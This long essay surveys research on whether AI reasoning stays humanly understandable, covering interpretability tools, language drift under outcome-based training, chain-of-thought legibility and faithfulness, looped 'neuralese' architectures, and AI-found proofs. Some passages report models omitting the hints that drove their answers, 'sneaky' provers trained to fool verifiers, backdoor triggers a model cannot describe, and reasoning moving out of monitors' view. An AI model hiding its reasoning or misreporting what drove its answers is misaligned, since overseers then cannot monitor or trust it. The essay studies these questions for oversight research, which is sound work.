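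The table entry for 6 and 9 also became active in other tasks, such as predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. Pierucci and colleagues mention a study that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate. To find the day three days after Saturday, a model can move three sevenths of the way round the circle. People seldom picture the week this way, but anyone who can read a clock will understand it.

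### Turning activity into words

Tracing computations one at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to translate a model's internal state directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The second predicts the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the predicted numbers as close as possible to the originals.

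They measure how much survives the translation with

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

The lost part is not a measure of alien thought, since some of it may be noise or detail that did not fit into 500 tokens. Some of the loss may also come from incomplete training, as scores were still improving slowly with more training. But some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe its own hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect it.

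The two models could also achieve a high score by developing a private code, in which descriptions don't mean what they appear to mean. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the second model was relying mostly on the meaning. Individual claims in the descriptions were still often false, though claims about the general theme were more reliable. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

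Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of its internal state already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, and turned both versions back into numbers. When they added the difference between the two to the model's state, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

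The descriptions are readable partly because, before the main training, the researchers taught the first model to imitate summaries written in ordinary English. Another Claude model had written these summaries, listing what a language model would probably be attending to. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. So human language can encode much of what goes on inside a model, but a system trained only to pass that information on will not necessarily use human language to do it.

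Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a narrower method, the Jacobian lens, which finds internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the model's internal state would shift its later output, then average the result over 1,000 texts. (A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.) Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce the word.

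In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model silently chose a sport. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported it had been thinking of rugby.

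These word-like patterns never made up more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. For a typical single concept the figure was 6–7%, but this small part controlled what the model could report. Replacing it with the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remaining 93% or so did this in only 5% of trials.

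A further experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives reason to doubt that most of a model's thinking is alien. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech was coming next. The model had used a familiar grammatical category without putting it into words, as native speakers do all the time.

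The lens also misses any concept that takes more than one token to express. This helps explain why the autoencoders recover so much more, since a paragraph can convey more than a short list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that improved versions of the lens already pick up more of the model's intermediate steps.

People cannot describe most of what their own brains do. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the word-like patterns with the workspace in the human brain that makes some information available for speech and reasoning, according to a leading theory. They see several close similarities. If the comparison holds, models resemble us in having a small part they can report, but we would still know little about whether the larger part they cannot report resembles ours.

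### Can people label what they find?

Some researchers now think that networks are easier to read than the field has assumed. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire has studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary checks of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, puts the share with one main job at roughly 90%. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (Strictly, these are shares of "poles", since a neuron can be active in either a positive or a negative direction.)

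Many neurons that had seemed to do unrelated things turned out to have developed from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Shone and Dunlap (2026) add some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

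Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. Still, they suggest that few individual neurons represent alien concepts, unless people are labeling neurons too generously. A label like "surprise" may fit most of the cases that activate a neuron but miss the rule that determines the rest. Researchers can test a label by having someone use it to predict when the neuron will be active in new text. Even perfect labels for every neuron would not explain what thousands of them do together.

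Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for that complete explanation, but on 3 December 2026 it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, though not yet as a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

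That a full account is hard to give is weak evidence for the alien-mind view, since markets are also hard to explain fully, even though they consist entirely of human choices. One reason for the change matters more here, which is that Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Lindsey, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who want to follow its thinking will therefore depend more on tools for examining the model's internals.

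### Searching for concepts that people lack

Most tools for finding concepts inside models start from a human concept. To find out whether a model represents deception, researchers label examples as honest or deceptive and look for a pattern in the model that separates the two. Other methods start from a list of visual concepts or a description of a personality trait. Even when a method finds patterns without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can name the patterns. Models have room for an enormous number of possible concepts, yet researchers keep finding ones they already know, perhaps because those are the ones they look for. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe.

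Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose to look for structures first and name them last. To count as a xeno-representation, a candidate has to pass three tests. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of situations. Changing it must have a specific effect on the model's later computation or behaviour. Finally, verbal descriptions of it must remain weak or inconsistent even though the structure is stable.

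The second test needs controls, because pushing a network's state in almost any direction will change something. Researchers should compare the candidate's effect with the effects of random changes of the same size. They should also choose their measurements on one set of data and run the final test on another, since anyone who tries enough patterns and outcomes will find a striking match by luck. The effect does not have to make sense to a person. For example, the first and fifteenth words of a reply could become more likely to contain the letter "a", though that pattern would fail the third test because a person can describe it in a sentence.

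The third test is the hardest to apply, because when people can't find words for a model's concept, the reason may lie more with them than with the model. English has no single everyday words for the two blues that Russian speakers call *goluboy* and *siniy*, but English speakers can learn the difference from a paint chart. Smell is a harder case. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that maps molecules by odour. The map captures similarities that people perceive but often struggle to name, and predicts how the noses and brains of distantly related animals respond. Most of us would need training to put the map's dimensions into words, even though we can already smell what they represent.

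Pierucci and colleagues do not report any representation that has passed all three tests. They argue mathematically that finite descriptions cannot cover every possible distinction, but this does not show that trained models use any of the uncovered ones. Researchers could look for such a representation in the neurons that Cammarata has not yet understood and in the variation that autoencoders lose, but so far these are only unexplained.

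The closest thing to evidence that AI systems have concepts people could not have comes from experiments in which the systems had to cooperate. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Satwik Kottur and others, whose agents invented codes that let them complete a shared task almost perfectly. In another experiment they cite, agents that began with human language drifted away from it once training rewarded them only for succeeding at a task, unless the researchers added constraints to prevent this. Both experiments produced messages that were hard for people to interpret, but neither established that the messages expressed ideas a person could not have.

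## What training on results does to the way models reason

The agents that drifted away from human language did so because their training rewarded success at a task, regardless of how they talked. Developers now train leading language models partly the same way. A chain of thought is under even less pressure to be readable than those agents' messages were, because it only has to be useful to the model that writes it.

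### Why the reward doesn't depend on the wording

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in unusual detail. The researchers took a model fresh from pretraining and asked it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. They sampled 16 responses to every question. Apart from a reward for using the tags properly, a response's score r depended only on whether the final answer was right. They then compared each response with the rest of its group:

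advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely. A right response in clear English gets the same advantage as one that jumbles English and Chinese.

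The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition for American high school students.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the point formally. If x is a question, z a chain of thought and y the right answer, training raises

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought. A model could replace all its usual chains with gibberish and keep the same total, as long as it still reached the right answer from the gibberish. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding correct answers therefore allows a model's language to drift from human language without limit. Training on written examples sets a limit, because the loss rises as the model's probabilities move away from the examples.

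Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They measure drift by the divergence D(p‖q) between human writing and the model's, including the answers as well as the reasoning. Drift can therefore grow while the reasoning stays the same, so the proof doesn't show that superhuman reasoning has to become unreadable. Suppose 60% of people get a two-choice question right, whatever reasoning they write down first. A model that writes the same reasoning but picks the right answer 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 3.0 bits. At 99.9999% the divergence is 7.0 bits, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

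Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can be entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model wrote the usual faulty reasoning on problems people usually get wrong, then gave the right answer, its words would no longer have the same meaning. But the model might instead learn to write the sound reasoning that a few people manage. That would also count as drift, because few people write it, but anyone could still read it.

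### What keeps the reasoning in words

The model produces its own practice material, so training can reinforce only what it already writes occasionally, which at the start is human-like text. *TRACE* (2026) cites work by Yue and others suggesting that this training may mostly make a model use some of its existing lines of reasoning more often. The habits that DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed fit this account fairly well. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps. Stopping to check one's work is a familiar human strategy.

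Developers usually also subtract a penalty proportional to how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the penalty's multiplier was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. A penalty like this can make a model change more slowly, but it does little to limit how much the model changes in the end.

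Words are also useful as working memory. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. To multiply 347 by 28, it can write that 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then add them to get 9,716. Ordinary notation works well for this because pretraining taught the model to read it. But only the model needs to be able to read the notes. Sullivan and Koller mention a 2026 study in which Zhu and others had models compress text into a form that people couldn't read but other models could still use with little loss.

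All of this should hold best on problems the pretrained model can already sometimes solve. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, drift appeared when the tasks were too new for training to simply draw out reasoning the model already had. If the same is true of larger models, it counts against the continuity view, since a superintelligence would work mostly on new problems.

The other main finding points to a less exotic explanation for the drift. Separate training runs that began with the same model and used the same data developed different linguistic habits. These habits seem to have changed the way slang does, because nothing stopped them from changing. If human language were holding the models back from some better medium of thought, one might expect the runs to head in the same direction.

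### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want AI to depend much less on human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that good human data is running out and can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. Silver and Sutton also object to having experts judge an AI's actions in advance, because the AI then can't discover strategies the experts underrate. They would reward it for the measurable consequences of its actions, such as students' exam results for an AI tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an AI climate scientist. As Physics World reported, Silver later told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

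Silver and Sutton's argument about language bears most directly on the alien-mind view. A model that can add tokens to its own text can in principle carry out any algorithm, but they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for doing so. A system that learned how to think from experience might find more efficient mediums, such as continuous quantities instead of words. This is plausible, since human language evolved for people to talk to one another. But the argument doesn't establish how large the gain would be, or whether current training methods would achieve it.

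Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more through trial and error.

However, AlphaProof still began with human proofs. The ratio of a thousand to one understates their influence, because they determined which proofs the program could find at first, and therefore what it could learn from next. DeepSeek's researchers skipped human examples of reasoning because they thought these might limit the model, but they still started from a network trained on a vast amount of human text. Silver and Sutton grant that learning from experience can include learning from people. A dog has only its own experience to go on, yet people fill a large part of it.

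The reply holds only as long as developers work this way. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games, and the researcher Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all.

Silver and Sutton also warn that an AI trained only on human thought would inherit human mistakes. Such an AI might have explained physical events by spirits 5,000 years ago and by Newton's laws 300 years ago. Progress beyond each way of thinking took experiments. This is a good argument for letting AI run experiments, but people made all these changes, and students now learn the resulting physics. Evidence from the world can therefore overturn human beliefs and still lead to ideas that humans can understand.

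### How readable the reasoning is

Illegible text is only one reason people might be unable to follow a model's reasoning. The text may be clear but leave out what decided the answer, or the model may never have put the reasoning into text.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced the mixing to training on results. Given 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained on results, switched languages on 77.4% of them, compared with 8.8% for a related model trained on written examples and human preferences. The researchers also found that mixing increased as training on results continued.

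A bilingual reader would understand most of the switches. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, the model might use the English word "undefined", which is more precise than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two. Only about 4% of its tokens were in the other language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the mix of languages in a model's text mirrors the mix in its internal representations, so in this respect the text is fairly good evidence of what happens inside the model.

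When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to stay in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for the earlier R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling.

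DeepSeek tested a smaller model with and without a reward for keeping to one language, calculated as the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to that language. Language consistency steadily worsened during training without the reward but held with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and slightly reduced performance in coding, so developers can prevent this kind of drift with little loss in performance.

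Sullivan and Koller give a stranger example of drift, a passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains the phrases "forging above" and "Ear illusions" between ordinary remarks about finishing some code. They also give a mild example from "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge.

A 2025 study by Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably reduced performance. Panfilov and others found similar passages in 2026. Jose's result is some of the best evidence that models use text people cannot read, but it doesn't show that the text expresses ideas people lack. The text might be a private shorthand for familiar steps, or it might help because each extra token gives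 the network more time to compute.

Models' reasoning was usually legible in 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used an AI grader to score models' reasoning for legibility, and none of it scored below 50%. The grader also judged whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99% on this measure, and the other models scored about 95–98%. An AI grader may find text readable that a person would not, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

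Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a less capable reader could use a reasoning model's chain of thought. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models, gave two much weaker models the beginning of each one, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length.

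The trend has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate of the 12 models and came first for helpfulness, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came eleventh. Reasoning can also be unhelpful for ordinary reasons, without being alien. For example, an accountant's private notes skip steps that a trainee would need.

### The accuracy lost by being checkable

An older experiment shows that reasoning can quickly become unreadable when training doesn't reward clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, then became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution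 was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

Children can solve these problems, so ideas beyond human understanding can't have made the solutions unreadable. Unreadable text is therefore weak evidence of alien thought, even when it comes from a very capable model. The training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but it wasn't enough to keep the solutions readable.

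Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, called the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, people also became better at judging the helpful solutions. This transfer from small models to people somewhat supports Roytburg and colleagues' use of weak models as readers.

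The clearer prover was less accurate than one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the clearer prover and 80% for the other.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by using separate models. They trained one model only to solve problems, then trained another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of a set of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They also suggest that part of the original loss in accuracy may have come from making the prover write its proof without thinking first.

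This result supports the continuity view more for a model's answers than for the process that produces them. The second model earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, so its proof doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning. Like the grandmaster's explanation of the chess program's queen sacrifice, the proof can show why the answer is right without showing how the solver reached it.

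### Readable reasoning that leaves out the cause

A perfectly clear chain of thought can also fail to show how the model reached its answer. *TRACE* brings together several experiments on this. In 2023 Turpin and others found that a model's written explanation can misreport the factors that drive its answer. In the same year, Lanham and others cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same, so the model can't have depended much on the text. Chen and others later tested models trained with reinforcement learning on questions that came with a hint. The models mentioned the hint in only a minority of the cases where they used it.

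Such omissions don't make the underlying reasoning alien, since people also take hints and then give other reasons for their answers. But readable text isn't proof of humanlike thought, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 in addition shows.

The omissions also vary with the difficulty of the problem. A model that can answer an easy question in one step can write anything beforehand and still be right. When a problem is too hard for one step, the model has to do some of the work in the text, though not all of that work has to be in plain words.

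### Reasoning without words

An ordinary language model passes its internal state through a fixed number of layers and then chooses a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Later steps can use earlier internal states as well as the tokens. But a line of reasoning can pass through only as many layers as the network has before the model must write a token to continue it.

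A network could also keep working on its internal state without choosing a token. The popular name for this kind of reasoning is "neuralese" (Linch, 2026, *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*). One way to build it is a looped transformer, which sends the state through the same layers several times before each token. Looping 32 layers twice gives the same depth as using 64 layers once. A more radical design would carry the state forward indefinitely, so the model might solve a whole problem before writing a word.

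Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model, so that some of its reasoning would not appear in its chain of thought. Pachocki responded that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which quotes this response, guesses that Astra loops three or four times. If so, Astra does somewhat more unwritten reasoning per token than older models but still needs written reasoning for complex tasks.

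The same essay includes an AI-compiled survey of research models. One model, Huginn, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. Later, larger models have used fewer, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. In another study, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. For now, long stretches of wordless reasoning seem to be hard to train or not worth the computing power. But the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that if Astra can make use of more loops than it currently runs, OpenAI could easily increase its depth.

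Models can also do more reasoning without writing it out, even when their design stays the same. In his September essay, Pachocki reports that improved pretraining has made OpenAI's models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives this as one reason the company can rely less on the chain of thought. Another is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

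Pachocki reports that better imitation of human text makes a model's visible reasoning less necessary. This complicates the view that pretraining keeps AI close to people while training on results moves it away. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also describes experiments on openly available models, which suggested that 1.3 times as many layers let a model handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning, though its author isn't very confident in the exact figure.

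A model can use human concepts even in reasoning it never writes out, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it silently worked out 3² − 2. But that calculation has only two steps, and a long silent proof would be far harder to follow.

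## Whether people can understand what AI discovers

People may be able to learn from an AI's discovery even when they can't follow how the AI made it. A chess player who knows nothing about neural networks can study an engine's moves, and a mathematician can study a proof without knowing how a model found it. The continuity view could therefore be right even if AIs do much of their reasoning without putting it into words, as long as people can learn the results.

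### Learning from game-playing programs

People have the longest experience of this with board games. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players seldom put one so early. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it began to play against itself, and it estimated the chance that a person would choose this move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later understood how the move had helped.

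AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself millions of times. In chess it overtook the strongest conventional engine within hours. During training it rediscovered the openings people play most, which gives some support to Viteri's argument that very different starting points can lead to similar minds. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues also found ideas familiar to human players in its network, such as how well protected the king is.

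But AlphaZero had also picked up ideas that people didn't have. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published an attempt to find some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers paired continuations that it preferred with ones that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal state, a list of numbers, in each. They then searched for a direction v such that

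v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for every pair, where z⁺ is the state in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the state in the rejected one. If the two states were (2, 5) and (3, 1), the direction (0, 1) would satisfy the condition, because it picks out the second number in each list, and 5 is larger than 1. The researchers looked for directions that used as few of the numbers as possible, since a simple direction is more likely to stand for a single idea.

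A direction like this could still be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better at choosing the full version's moves in new positions. Second, they tried to reconstruct the direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in games between strong human players, and counted the concept as new if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction.

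Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the ideas to them in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This is good evidence that a machine can find ideas people lack and that people can then learn them. It is weaker evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had excluded the concepts that the weaker program failed to learn. The study also had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

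Pierucci and colleagues expect people to struggle to describe xeno-representations. But the grandmasters improved by studying examples without a verbal explanation, which suggests that people might still learn to use such concepts even if nobody has put them into words.

Go professionals as a whole seem to have learned from machines too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players also tried new moves more often. Part of the improvement probably comes from memorising openings the programs often play.

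### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may have been mathematics' own move 37.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, an error of about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000.

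Alpöge released the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a day of checks at the University of Waterloo. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checking programs accepted it. So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody has read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

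Alpöge had thought it wrong to publish a written version that nobody could read. In his announcement, he mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began with the observation that any real number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge later called the page count a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge wrote.

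The strategy of the proof is easier to follow than its details. A nonzero whole number has a size of at least 1, so a whole number whose size is less than 1 must be zero. The proof builds large families of mathematical objects, then uses a much more elaborate version of this rule to set a minimum size for them and separate estimates to set a maximum. The same very large term appears in both limits. Comparing the limits cancels that term and leaves a limit on how far the primes can deviate from their expected frequency. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem.

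*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components. According to the atlas, nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate, and the hypothesis follows from that estimate in two well-understood steps.

Much of the proof's length came from the way Alpöge and Claude produced it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. Difficult ideas probably weren't what made the original so long, since a small team removed over 99% of it in less than a week. However, a shorter proof isn't always clearer. The edition Sernau's team made for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one.

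Explaining the proof has taken longer than shortening it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who had Claude draft it and states exactly which steps it assumes without proof.

The remaining obstacle may be the breadth of knowledge the proof requires. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on basically all the number theory of the last fifty years, and Alpöge admits to little mastery of one of the areas it relies on. People developed these theories and teach them to students, but perhaps nobody knows all of them well. In this respect the proof resembles the market prices that Farrell and colleagues discuss.

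Alpöge thinks the trouble is that mathematicians don't yet have the right concepts. McBurnett quotes him as calling any real difficulty "an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, someone will eventually find definitions that shorten the argument and make the proof understandable, much as the concept of entropy did for thermodynamics. This is a hope, though better definitions have shortened several famous proofs.

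Human proofs can be just as hard to check. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

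### Shorter discoveries

Other AI results from 2026 are much shorter. A rotation about a vertical axis changes the direction of most arrows but leaves an arrow along the axis where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the rotation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operation on an infinite-dimensional space of a standard kind (a complex Hilbert space) has one other than the whole space and the zero vector. On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes it as a five-page paper signed by Claude. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks.

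Five pages is short even by human standards. In the 1980s Per Enflo published a 100-page paper giving a counterexample to the same claim for a wider class of spaces. The journal published it about six years after he submitted it. A five-page paper can still be dense, but an expert can expect to get through it in days or weeks.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also simplified quickly. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of those choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 choices. The hypothesis held that in the hardest cases every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October OpenAI released an AI-made refutation, with a Lean proof, that gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n)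 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of another such method without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

A result can also be short and easy to check without showing how it was found. The exponential function is locally invertible, meaning it can be undone near any point. But e⁰ and e^(2πi) both equal 1, so no single inverse works everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that this never happens with polynomials: if a polynomial map from a complex space of two or more dimensions to itself is locally invertible everywhere, it has an inverse for the whole space. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A person can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating a determinant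 and finding two inputs that give the same output.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) agrees that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand but finds it much harder to see where it came from. The mathematician Terence Tao soon posted a "digestion," as he called it, that tried to make the counterexample seem natural. Weinreich objects that Tao's explanation itself reported thoughts Tao had obtained from AI. He compares this to an old trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game and lose the other, or to draw both, but only relays moves between the real players.

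The comparison is fair for someone who only passes on an AI's explanation. But people learn most of their mathematics from explanations that someone else wrote, and a student who can then solve new problems has understood it. Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters this way, with puzzles they hadn't seen. Weinreich's stronger claim is that mathematicians need to write up an argument themselves to understand it properly. If so, people will understand what they learn from AI explanations less deeply than they understood their own results. That would be because of how people learn, and wouldn't make the ideas alien.

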